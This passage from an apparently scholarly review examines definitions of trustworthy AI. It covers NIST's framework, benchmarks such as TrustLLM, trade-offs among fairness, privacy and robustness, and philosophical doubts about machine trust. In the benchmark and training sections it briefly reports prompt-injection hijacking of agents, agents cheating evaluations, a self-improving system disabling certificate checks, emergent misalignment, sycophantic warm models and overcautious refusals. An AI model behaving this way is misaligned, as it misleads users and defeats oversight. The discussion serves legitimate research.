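The first five rows of the table are full. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a medical review, divides trustworthy AI into the same five "branches", with openness taking the form of explainability. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lists were not written independently. Pu and colleagues assembled their eight groups from the EU guidelines, NIST's framework, TrustLLM, the list by Li and colleagues and a survey on language models. Liu and colleagues also started from the EU guidelines.

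Reproducibility, corrigibility and the environment each appear only once. Reproducibility means that other researchers can repeat the work and get the same result. Corrigibility, which Pu and colleagues pair with human control, means that a system cooperates when authorised people correct it or shut it down. This is an obvious concern with software that rewrites itself, but less of one with the image classifiers that many earlier researchers had in mind.

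The same word can also refer to different properties in different lists. Liu and colleagues treat safety largely as withstanding altered inputs, such as road signs modified to fool a car. TrustLLM's safety tests concern misuse and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. Pu and colleagues define safety as preventing unacceptable harm from a system's outputs or actions. A chatbot that answers a patient's ordinary question by recommending a dangerous combination of drugs is unsafe by this definition, but it might pass the other tests, since nobody altered an input or tried to misuse it.

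*POLARIS* (2024), a framework for developers, has only four headings: fairness, explainability, security and privacy. Its "security" includes accuracy, reliability and reproducibility as well as resistance to attack. A supplier who has followed the framework correctly could therefore give a buyer a table of accuracy figures as evidence of security.

### How an item gets on a list

Some authors derive their items from principles. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) derives six requirements from the four principles in the EU guidelines. It leaves environmental well-being, safety and several other things off the list but recommends a "foundational commitment" to them. Liu and colleagues also derive six items from the four principles, but theirs include environmental well-being. The expert group that wrote the guidelines derived seven. A principle as broad as "prevention of harm"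 can justify almost any item, so derivation can't settle which ones belong.

Authors can instead survey the literature and list what researchers study. Liu and colleagues do this openly. They call human agency and oversight "as important as" their six aspects, but leave them for a section on future directions because there is little research on them, especially on computational methods. This makes sense for a survey of computational methods, but it is a backwards way to define trustworthiness because it favours properties that computer scientists already know how to work on.

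Organisations also choose items to suit their own aims. *Never trust, always verify* (2022) compares the lists of many governments and companies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, puts inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being first. Neither IBM's list nor Microsoft's has an environmental item, and IBM's five properties don't include accountability. These omissions may be innocent, but a company that writes its own list can leave out any standard it would fail to meet.

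Wing recounts that an early white paper on trustworthy computing named four pillars: security, privacy, reliability and business integrity. Business integrity concerned whether the seller behaves responsibly towards its customers. None of the five lists includes it, though accountability partly overlaps with it.

### The instruction to NIST

In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the White House told NIST to revise its framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The instruction is in a section on free speech, which also calls for the government to buy AI that reflects truth "rather than social engineering agendas".

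More than a year later, NIST still describes the framework as "being revised". In a March 2026 presentation, NIST repeated the instruction and listed the revised framework among the work ahead. It has continued to build on the old version. In April, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlined a supplement for operators of critical infrastructure.

NIST could carry out the instruction without changing its list of seven characteristics, since none of them is about climate change, misinformation or workforce diversity. In the framework's introduction, NIST mentions that AI can help or harm the environment. In later passages, it asks organisations to assess and document the environmental impact of training and managing their models, and to prioritise diversity, equity and inclusion in the teams that manage AI risks. If NIST deletes those passages, companies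 that follow the framework will no longer be prompted to record their models' energy use, even though the official definition of trustworthy AI will not change.

It is harder to predict what NIST will do with fairness. Fairness is one of the seven characteristics, but NIST's introduction says AI can worsen "inequitable" outcomes, which an official could read as a reference to equity. NIST's choice will matter abroad too. *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026), a talk by the head of a NIST AI division, quotes IBM's advice that American diplomats use the framework to align allies' AI policies. Allies that also follow the OECD's principles would then have one list that begins with sustainable development and another that NIST had edited to remove climate change.

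Schlenoff's slides describe the framework's aim as "effective and reliable AI", whereas the 2023 text used "trustworthy and responsible development and use". The slides still mention trustworthiness repeatedly, so this difference is weak evidence of a change in aim. The terminology around the framework is also changing. Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for "superintelligence". By the next day, NIST had a topic page headed "Super intelligence", which still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

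### Parts of trustworthiness and evidence for it

Pu and colleagues describe trustworthiness as whether reliance on a system is justified for its intended use. This suggests a test for each property on a list. Suppose everyone already knew exactly how a system would behave. The property is part of trustworthiness if it would still matter to people deciding whether to rely on the system. Otherwise, it is only evidence of how the system will behave.

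Privacy passes this test, because a patient who knows that a health app will leak her records has a reason not to use it. Reproducibility and auditability fail, because nobody would need to repeat the developers' experiments or audit the model if everyone already knew how the model behaved. They are valuable only because people usually don't know this.

Other items are mixed. Explanations are largely evidence, but a rejected borrower may also be owed one so that she can contest the decision. Accountability matters even when everyone knows the error rate, since a patient who accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk still cares whether someone will compensate her if she is harmed. It helps make the whole arrangement trustworthy, including the company behind the system. NIST's diagram of the seven characteristics partly reflects these differences by placing "accountable and transparent" alongside all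 the others, because it relates to each of them.

Usability is usually good for reasons other than trustworthiness. A clumsy program that gives correct answers wastes people's time, but they can still rely on the answers. However, this depends on the intended use. If an emergency dispatcher can't find the right button within ten seconds, bad design is a reason not to depend on the program.

Keeping transparency separate from aspects such as privacy and fairness prevents a system from scoring higher because of evidence that it is untrustworthy. Suppose a bank publishes an honest report showing that its lending program leaks customers' data and treats women unfairly. On a checklist that includes transparency, the program now looks better than it did before the report, even though the report is good evidence that the program is untrustworthy and that customers shouldn't use it.

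### Can a model be untrustworthy because of its energy use?

AI's energy use has grown greatly since Liu and colleagues put the environment on their list. They cited an estimate that training BERT, a language model from 2018, emitted about 1,400 pounds (635 kg) of carbon dioxide, comparable to a return flight across America. Based on the local electricity grids, Meta put the emissions from training its three Llama 3.1 models in 2024 at 11,390 tonnes, about 18,000 times as much. Meta also reported a figure of zero, reasoning that it buys enough renewable energy to match all the electricity it uses. A company can therefore report very different emissions depending on which method it chooses.

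A single use of a model takes little energy. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours. A hundred such prompts a day would use about 9 kilowatt-hours a year, which an average American home uses in seven or eight hours. Google's figure leaves out training, and an agent that works on a task for hours needs far more. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres of all kinds used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity. It expected the total to reach about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI as the main cause of the growth.

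Liu and colleagues argue for including the environment in the list because sustainable development and the long-term prosperity of civilisation depend on it. That is a reason to limit emissions, but it doesn't show that emissions make an accurate, fair and safe model untrustworthy.

A better argument starts from fairness, which is on every list even though it often protects people who don't use the system. A rejected borrower didn't choose the bank's program, just as a family living next to a data centre didn't choose its gas turbines. The family also depends on the operator to keep the air clean. If harm to the borrower can make a system untrustworthy, it seems arbitrary to ignore harm to the family.

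The main argument against including energy use in these lists is that it gives people no reason to doubt what a model does. A hospital's scan-reading program gives the same answers whether it runs on hydropower or coal, so a radiologist has the same grounds for relying on it either way.

This also suggests a reply about fairness. An unfair lending program wrongs applicants by doing its job badly, because the bank relies on it to decide who gets a loan, but running the program produces emissions however well it decides. The family by the data centre may have good reason to distrust the operator, particularly if it promised that the turbines would be temporary, but they would have the same complaint if the data centre hosted video games.

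The argument against counting energy use as part of trustworthiness seems stronger, except for systems meant to save energy. A city that buys a program to cut its heating bills can't rely on one that uses more electricity than it saves. In other cases, running a wasteful model may be irresponsible without making the model untrustworthy. NIST's introduction similarly lists sustainability as a concern of "responsible AI" but not as a characteristic of trustworthy AI. The EU guidelines, however, include environmental well-being among their seven requirements. Anyone who applies them strictly has to decide how much energy is too much, and should presumably allow more for cancer screening than for generating poems.

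### How benchmarks turn a list into scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing models. *DecodingTrust* (2023), an early benchmark for trustworthiness, covers eight "perspectives": toxicity, stereotype bias, privacy, machine ethics, fairness and three kinds of robustness. The robustness tests use text altered to cause mistakes, text in unfamiliar styles or on unfamiliar topics, and prompts with misleading examples.

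For each perspective, the testers gave models many chances to fail and counted the failures. For instance, they tested whether a model agreed with stereotyped statements about groups of people and whether it would reveal real email addresses from its training data. They also ran tests under hostile instructions. Suppose a model agrees with 8% of stereotyped statements normally and 60% when a prompt tells it to be biased. If both conditions count equally, the average failure rate is 34%, which gives a score of 66 out of 100. If the hostile condition gets a tenth of the weight, the score is 87. The right weight depends on how often users will try to provoke the model, which a benchmark designer can only guess.

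GPT-4 came first on all three kinds of robustness. Llama 2, a model with downloadable weights, came first on toxicity, stereotype bias, privacy and fairness. GPT-4 usually did better than its predecessor GPT-3.5 on standard tests, but hostile prompts misled it more easily, possibly because it followed instructions more precisely.

TrustLLM followed in 2024. The review *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024) describes TrustLLM's tests of 16 models on more than 30 datasets. They cover only six of its eight aspects, leaving out transparency and accountability. Those two depend on what a developer publishes and who answers for the model's mistakes, so a tester can't measure them by questioning the model. A model can therefore score high on TrustLLM even if its developer discloses nothing.

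Some aspects also change when testers make them measurable. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how TrustLLM divides machine ethics into implicit ethics, explicit ethics and emotional awareness. Emotional awareness includes a model's ability to recognize its own capabilities and mission and to understand human emotions. Understanding emotions is useful in a chatbot, but it can also help someone deceive people.

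TrustLLM found that models that were good at recognising stereotypes, or at judging whether one sentence follows from another, tended to be more trustworthy overall. It also found that some models were overcautious and refused harmless requests. A test that counts only bad outputs misses this problem, because a chatbot that refuses every request never produces anything toxic. Testers also need to include harmless requests and count refusals of them as failures.

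No benchmark in this line has made the environment a central aspect. HELM, another benchmark from the same period, comes closest. *Can We Trust AI Agents?* (2024) reports that HELM compared 30 models on seven measures, including efficiency.

*From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a research workshop on trustworthy language technology, describes DecodingTrust and TrustLLM as snapshots. The models they tested are long out of date, and developers can train newer models on their published questions. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) keeps the six aspects that TrustLLM tested, but its software generates new test cases instead of using a fixed set. The paper also covers models that produce or interpret images.

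Testers have moved further from fixed questions when evaluating agents. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, built a copy of an office software suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and tested whether hidden instructions in such files could hijack an agent. The center's search program repeatedly modifies attacks until it finds strong ones and measures how much effort that takes. NIST reports that ordinary security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt. The center has also published research on agents that cheat in evaluations to get higher scores.

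An agent that changes itself needs repeated testing. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which a self-improving system encountered tasks involving websites with irregular security certificates. The system added a standing instruction to skip checking whether a website is genuine. Its later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for unrelated tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. Testing the original system would not have revealed the flaw, which did not exist yet.

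In August 2026 NIST published a draft method for organisations to design their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this method with "one-size-fits-all tests". A hospital could test a triage program on the kinds of patients it sees, which no general benchmark can do. But a supplier that designs its own test could leave out the patients its program handles badly, and the hospital would have no common score for comparing the program with a rival.

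## When aspects conflict

A list of aspects such as accuracy and privacy defines trustworthy AI only if it comes with a rule for mixed results. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two triage programs, one that is more accurate and one that leaks less information about the patients in its training data. From the list alone, the hospital knows what to measure, but not which program to buy or whether either is trustworthy.

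Liu and colleagues write that an ideal system would satisfy all six of their aspects at once, but accept that this is sometimes impossible. In those cases they advise a trade-off "according to our needs", but don't specify whose needs count. A hospital may care most about a program's accuracy, while a former patient whose records trained the program may care more about privacy.

Aspects can also support each other. Liu and colleagues cite research in which training image classifiers to resist altered pictures made their explanations easier to read, and other research in which training for readable explanations made classifiers more robust. When aspects do conflict, the cause may be mathematical or a limitation of current methods. A buyer can ask a supplier to fix a conflict caused by current methods, but has to accept a mathematical one.

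### A conflict within fairness

The best-known mathematical conflict is within a single aspect, fairness. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that high-risk ratings were about equally accurate for both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that both findings could be true and why they tend to occur together.

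Three measures are involved. Precision is the share of people with a high-risk rating who go on to reoffend. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders who got a low-risk rating. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who got a high-risk rating. Here is how a program might rate 100 people from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk rating | 40 | 16 |
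| Non-reoffenders | 50 | 80 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk rating | 10 | 4 |
| Precision | 40/50 = 0.8 | 16/20 = 0.8 |
| Miss rate | 10/50 = 0.2 | 4/20 = 0.2 |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

The program is equally precise for both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But among people who do not reoffend, members of group A are four times as likely as members of the other group to get a high-risk rating.

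To see why, let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the precision and m the miss rate. Correct high-risk ratings make up p(1 − m) of the group. For each correct rating there are (1 − v)/v wrong ones, so wrong ratings make up p(1 − m)(1 − v)/v of the group. Dividing by the share of non-reoffenders, 1 − p, gives Chouldechova's formula:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

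For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. Only the first factor differs, and it depends on how often people reoffend, which the program's designers don't control.

They could close the gap only by making another measure unequal. If they raised group B's false positive rate to 20% and left its miss rate alone, its precision would fall to 0.5, so half of its high-risk ratings would be wrong. If they cut group A's false positive rate to 5% and kept its precision, the program would miss 80% of that group's reoffenders. The formula proves that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no program, whatever its data or algorithm, can equalise all three measures unless its high-risk ratings are always right.

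Better predictions shrink the gap. With a precision of 0.95 and a miss rate of 0.05, the false positive rates would be 5% and 1.25%.

In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If precision and miss rates had been equal for both groups, this difference alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was higher, mainly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

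The formula doesn't show whether COMPAS was fair. It takes the reoffending rates as given, although the data record only offences that came to official notice, and police may watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. It also can't determine which measure should be equal. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one" and points out that a rating's effect depends on its use. False positives do the harm if a high-risk rating leads to a longer sentence, but if it leads to extra support, the people harmed are those the program misses. A list that includes "fairness" without naming a measure therefore leaves open which of two programs is fairer.

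### Privacy and small groups

Developers usually achieve differential privacy, which limits any one record's influence on the model, by changing how they train the model. In ordinary training, each example pushes the model's parameters in the direction that would reduce its error on that example. Private training clips these pushes, meaning it shortens any that exceed a set length, and then adds random noise to their sum.

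Differentially private training clips each example's gradient to limit its effect on the model, then adds noise. Both steps tend to hurt small groups. A model that has seen few examples of a group makes larger errors on them, so their gradients are larger and clipping shrinks them more. The group also contributes fewer gradients, so the noise obscures more of their combined effect.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that differentially private training can reduce accuracy more for underrepresented groups. Using a standard set of handwritten digits, they cut the number of training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone. Without privacy, the model recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. With private training at ε = 6.23, it still recognised 98% of 2s but only 77% of 8s. Private training clips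 gradients and adds noise to them. Clipping alone left accuracy on 8s at 93%, so most of the drop occurred only when the two were combined. Accuracy also fell more for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English.

*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports that on two census datasets, differential privacy didn't always reduce accuracy more for the smaller group. The outcome also depended on the type of model and how complicated each group's data were.

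Later work reduced the conflict considerably. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) studied methods that adjust the clipping limit during training. As a model learns to fit the majority, most pushes get shorter and the limit falls with them, so the minority's pushes are clipped to almost nothing. In a toy example, 60% of the data points are near 0 and 40% near 1, so the average is 0.4, but the adjusting method estimates it as 0, the majority's value. Zhao and colleagues stop the limit from falling below a floor. On two image datasets, this raised accuracy on the worst-recognised class by more than 10 percentage points over the method without a floor, and by 5 points over a fixed limit.

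Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, trained a model on public images first and used differentially private training only for the medical data. The model scored a chest X-ray that shows a given condition above one that doesn't 89.24% of the time with privacy at ε = 8, and 89.97% of the time without privacy. Gaps between groups defined by age, sex and race were not systematically larger in the private models.

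Most of the damage in the digit experiment came from the training method rather than from differential privacy itself. Zhao and colleagues note that differential privacy protects groups much less than individuals, and that the protection weakens exponentially as a group grows. At ε = 0.1, adding ten people's records can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely, and for 500 people there is practically no limit. The definition therefore allows a private model to learn what an 8 looks like from 500 examples.

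For the smallest groups, protecting privacy conflicts with learning from their data. If only one patient in the data has a rare disease, a model that learned much from her record would reveal that she was in the data. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tests a defence that filters out training examples that are easy to expose, and finds that it removes more minority examples. In a related test without the defence, the measured leakage was 1.145 for a planted example from a minority and 0.043 for one from the majority. The paper calls the bias towards removing minority examples "in some sense definitional", because a model tends to memorise unusual examples, and memorised examples are the ones that leak.

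### Robustness and accuracy

The usual way to make an image classifier robust is to train it on pictures that a program has altered to fool it. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured how much this training reduces accuracy on small photographs of ten kinds of object. An ordinary model labelled 92.20% of the photographs correctly, but none after an attack that could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. A robustly trained model labelled 79.57% of the original photographs and 41.93% of the altered ones correctly.

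Tsipras and colleagues constructed a case in which accuracy and robustness to attack unavoidably conflict. A classifier has one strong clue that is right 95% of the time and that small changes can't reverse. It also has many weak clues that together are right more than 99% of the time, but an attacker can reverse all of them with tiny changes. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time, attacked or not. To do better on ordinary inputs, it has to rely on the weak clues. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if such a classifier makes errors at a rate δ on ordinary inputs, its accuracy under attack is at most 19δ, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack.

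Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the two need not conflict for real images. In one collection of photographs they studied, any two training images of different kinds of object differ by at least 54 steps in some colour value. An attack that changes each colour value by at most 8 steps therefore can't turn a photo of a cat into an image that is equally close to a photo of a dog. They prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for data separated like this. They attribute the conflict seen in practice to current training methods, though their proof doesn't provide a better one.

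Progress since then supports them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models published up to 2024 with ordinary ones. The most robust model for these photographs and this size of attack gets 93.6% of the original pictures and 75.28% of the altered ones right. It does better on both than the 2018 robust model, and is slightly more accurate on original pictures than that year's ordinary model.

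Ordinary models have improved too, and the best reach 99.5% accuracy. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the test. A robust model beat its counterpart in only two cases, each time by less than half a point.

Some of the remaining failures may be unavoidable. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people also got many of the altered pictures that still fooled its best model wrong. The argument from separation applies only where the classes are far apart. An early tumour may differ from healthy tissue by a few faint pixels, so a scan-reading program trained to ignore faint changes might miss it.

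### Explanations that reveal training data

Explanations can conflict with privacy because they give outsiders more information about the model. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) tests whether an attacker can use an explanation to find out if someone's record was in the training data. If the model was trained on patients at an HIV clinic, knowing that someone's record was included could reveal their diagnosis.

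The attack works because models are usually more certain about their training examples. When a model is certain, small changes to the input barely affect its output, so an explanation that lists each input feature's influence contains mostly small, similar numbers. When it is less certain, the numbers vary more. The attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the variation is below some threshold. Explanations based on testing many altered inputs resisted the attack better, but Shokri and colleagues warn that such inputs can be unrealistic and make the explanation less faithful.

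Another type of explanation justifies a decision by showing the training examples that influenced it most, which directly reveals those records. For some datasets, Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost all the training data by requesting enough explanations. Records of minorities were at particular risk, since unusual examples tend to have more influence.

Much of the leakage from explanations is avoidable. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image classifiers. With default settings, some leaked up to 74.9% more than earlier research reported. Adding a little noise, capping extreme values and hiding some of the numbers cut the leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost less than 3.3% of their usefulness on average.

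Another solution is to train the model itself with differential privacy. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) explains that anything calculated from a private model, including its explanations, has the same guarantee. The guarantee wouldn't cover an explanation that displays training records, because producing it means going back to the data. Private training also brings back the loss of accuracy, which may mostly affect small groups.

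### Side effects of training language models

Developers of language models usually train one model for several goals at once, and the effects are hard to predict. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained small open models on people's preferences for helpful and harmless answers, a standard step in making a chatbot. The models did better on tests of machine ethics, but they also agreed with more stereotypes, gave less truthful answers and leaked more private information.

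Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warm models' error rates on factual and medical questions were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. They were also more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief, especially if the user seemed sad. Models trained the same way to sound cold did not deteriorate like this, so the warmth seems to have been responsible. Warmth makes people trust a system, but training for it made these models less trustworthy.

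A fault in one aspect can also spread to others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the training examples included a harmless reason for wanting insecure code, such as a computer security class.

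These experiments show that a developer who improves a chatbot on one aspect needs to test the others again, though none of them proves that the aspects are incompatible.

### Three ways to reach a verdict

Suppose testers have scored two programs from 0 to 1 on accuracy, fairness and privacy. Program A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Program B scores 0.65 on all three.

One way to compare A and B is a weighted sum, in which each score counts in proportion to its importance. With equal weights, A gets 0.67 and B gets 0.65, so A wins. But if privacy counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, A drops to 0.62 and loses. The result changes when privacy's weight passes about 36%, just above the equal share of 33%. Suppliers who are free to set the weights can therefore often determine which one scores higher.

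Another way is to set a minimum for every aspect. If the minimum is 0.6, B passes and A fails because of its privacy score. This suits aspects that protect particular people, since a patient whose records leak gains little from the program's accuracy on everyone else. But a program with scores of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.59 would also fail, even though most hospitals would probably prefer it to B. Minimums can also be impossible to meet together. If a regulator required precision, miss rates and false positive rates to be exactly equal across groups, Chouldechova's formula implies that every imperfect program would fail wherever the groups' underlying rates differ.

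Testers can also publish a profile, which lists every score without a total. This is enough to choose between two programs when one is at least as good as the other on every aspect. Otherwise, readers have to decide for themselves which aspects matter more. A specialist buyer may want to do that, but a patient can't do much with six numbers, and an official who has to approve or reject a product still needs a rule for deciding.

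The methods can be combined. A hospital could reject any program below a minimum on safety or privacy, rank the rest by a weighted sum, and publish the full profile so that others can check its choice.

### Who sets the weights

Confiance.ai, a French programme with government funding, tried to turn such choices into an engineering procedure. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) describes its method for safety-critical systems such as aircraft and cars. The team arranges the aspects in a tree, with broad headings such as ethics and technology at the top and measurable properties at the bottom. It then chooses a measure for each property, converts the results to a common scale from 0 to 1, and combines them.

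The conversion already involves judgment. A 0 means a property is absent and a 1 means it is fully satisfied, but somebody has to decide whether an error rate of 1% should score 0.9 or 0.5. Mattioli and colleagues compare combining such different quantities to combining "oranges and apples". They recommend MACBETH, a technique that builds the scale from people's judgments of how much better one level of performance is than another.

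They also point out that a weighted sum treats the aspects as independent, although in practice they interact. They propose the Choquet integral instead, which gives weights to combinations of aspects as well as to single ones. Suppose a program scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.2 on robustness, and a rival scores 0.55 on both. With equal weights, both average 0.55. Suppose instead that each aspect has a weight of 0.2 alone, but the two together have a weight of 1. The first program scores at least 0.2 on both aspects, so that 0.2 gets the full weight of 1. Its remaining 0.7 on accuracy gets a weight of 0.2, which brings its total to 0.2 + 0.14 = 0.34. The rival still scores 0.55. This reflects the view that accuracy is worth little if it disappears in bad weather. The method requires setting more weights than a weighted sum does, up to 62 for six aspects.

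In this method the weights come from stakeholders' preferences, and the thresholds can come from AI and safety engineers. Mattioli and colleagues give AI scientists, safety engineers, certification auditors and end users as examples of stakeholders. These examples don't include pedestrians, who may have more at stake in a self-driving car's robustness than a passenger who wants a smooth ride. The calculation works whether or not pedestrians' preferences are included. In 2023 the last step, combining the scores, was still "work in progress".

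### How the three families handle conflict

Under the certification half of Huang's definition, a product has to meet every requirement, and exceeding one can't make up for missing another. An aviation authority, for example, wouldn't certify an aircraft with weak brakes even if its engines were unusually quiet. The people who write the requirements therefore settle conflicts in advance. If they demanded 95% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 80% on altered ones, the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison would fail both. They would then have to lower a threshold or keep such products off the market, and the formula "Certification + Explanation" doesn't specify which.

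The EU guidelines prescribe a procedure for handling conflicts. Their example is predictive policing, which may prevent crime but can intrude on liberty and privacy. Organisations should identify the interests at stake, assess each trade-off by its risk to ethical principles and fundamental rights, and document their reasons. Someone has to answer for the decision and keep reviewing it. If no trade-off is ethically acceptable, the organisation should not go ahead with the system in that form. Some rights, such as human dignity, cannot be traded off. The procedure makes a bad decision easier to challenge, provided that outsiders can see the documented reasons, but two careful organisations could still reach different conclusions.

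Multi-aspect frameworks often have no rule for resolving conflicts between aspects. Liu and colleagues say only that the choice depends on "our needs". NIST goes further than most. It warns that trade-offs are common and asks organisations to resolve them openly and justify their decisions, but it doesn't rank its seven characteristics or set a minimum for any of them. Two hospitals could therefore both follow the framework, yet one could approve a triage program for its accuracy and the other could reject it for its weak privacy.

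## Whether a machine can be trustworthy at all

Better rules for conflicts between aspects would not satisfy philosophers who think that no AI system can be trustworthy. Their objection applies to a network with a certificate and explanations, to a system that follows the EU guidelines and to one that does well on every aspect of a list. Each might be an excellent machine, but on this view "trustworthy" is the wrong word for any machine. The argument goes like this:

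1. Someone who trusts can suffer betrayal, but someone who merely relies can only suffer disappointment.
2. Only a being that has goodwill, or is responsible for its actions, can betray anyone.
3. AI systems have no goodwill and are not responsible for their actions.
4. To be trustworthy is to be a fitting object of trust.
5. Therefore no AI system is trustworthy, though some are reliable.

The first premise comes from Annette Baier's 1986 paper about trust between people. In 1996 the philosopher Karen Jones applied it to technology, concluding that trusting "is not an attitude that we can adopt toward machinery". *The trustification of AI* (Bareis, 2024) quotes her example of an old car, which can be reliable but not trustworthy because it has no will.

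Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues against the EU guidelines by considering three accounts of trust. Freiman's *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) summarises the argument. On the first account, we expect the other party to act out of goodwill, which AI lacks. On the second, we expect the other party to take moral responsibility, which AI can't do. On the third, we only calculate how likely the other party is to perform. AI can satisfy this account, but Ryan replies that such a calculation is a form of reliance rather than trust.

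Joshua Hatherley argued in *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020) that medical AI can be reliable but cannot be trustworthy, and that patients who have to rely on it may lose some trust in their doctors. Thomas Metzinger called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) explains that the argument's supporters think asking whether AI is trustworthy makes no more sense than asking what colour a number is. The argument therefore doesn't show that AI is untrustworthy. The supporters' view is awkward for cases like a free torch app that secretly copies its users' messages. Most people would call the app untrustworthy, but Ryan and Metzinger would have to say that only its makers are untrustworthy.

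A system that works well for a bad purpose is a good test of the replies. Suppose a criminal gang runs a chatbot that poses as a bank's help desk. It is polite, never crashes and answers questions about mortgages correctly. It also persuades one customer in ten to reveal a password, as the gang intended. Any useful account of trustworthiness should provide some grounds for criticizing this chatbot.

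### Trust without betrayal

One reply is that trust doesn't require the possibility of betrayal. Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò define trust in medical AI as a doctor's willingness to rely on a system without gathering more information about how well it works. For example, a radiologist might check every result from a scan-reading program at first, then stop checking after some months. On this account, she trusts the program once she stops, and she doesn't need any view about its motives to do so.

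Zanotti and colleagues doubt that the absence of monitoring is enough to distinguish trust from reliance. They also see no easy way to settle the matter, because philosophers disagree about which relationships count as trust. Ordinary language doesn't help much, since people say they trust even their bathroom scales.

The account correctly describes the bank customers as trusting the chatbot, because they stopped checking whom they were talking to. But it doesn't explain when trust is well placed, so it needs a separate account of that. Durán and Jongsma's reliabilism could supply one for medical results, because it lists the evidence that entitles a doctor to believe them. It would be less useful to the bank customers, because the chatbot's answers about mortgages are correct, and a long record of correct answers helps the fraud work.

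In *Trustworthy AI: responses to commentators* (2024), Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion offer a different counterexample to the link between trust and betrayal. The official motto of the United States is "In God we trust", yet an all-knowing and perfectly good God could not betray anyone. The example is less clear than they suggest, since believers in great distress sometimes feel that God has betrayed them. It still shows that people can trust someone whose betrayal they consider impossible. But believers also think God has goodwill, so the example doesn't show that people can trust a machine that has none.

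### Could AI have goodwill or responsibility?

Few philosophers claim that today's AI systems have goodwill or bear responsibility. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, observe that most writers on AI ethics assume that no machine is a moral agent, and hold people responsible for whatever an AI system "decides". The writers they cite agree on this but disagree about why, which suggests that the conclusion has wider support than any one argument for it.

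According to Zanotti and colleagues, Georg Starke and colleagues accept that a trustworthy thing needs intentions of some kind, but define intentions so weakly that a medical program could have them. The weaker the definition, the less reassuring it is that a program meets it. The gang's chatbot could also have intentions in a weak sense, and they would be bad ones.

Behaviour is also a poor guide to goodwill. Language models trained to sound warm made more factual errors than the originals, and nobody would infer from their tone that they cared about the people they misinformed. Ryan likewise would not infer ill will from the hostile answers of the model trained on insecure code.

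None of this rules out a future machine with real goodwill. Kelp and Simion reply that this possibility doesn't help people decide whether to trust current systems, some of which already diagnose certain cancers better than doctors do.

### Obligations that come from a function

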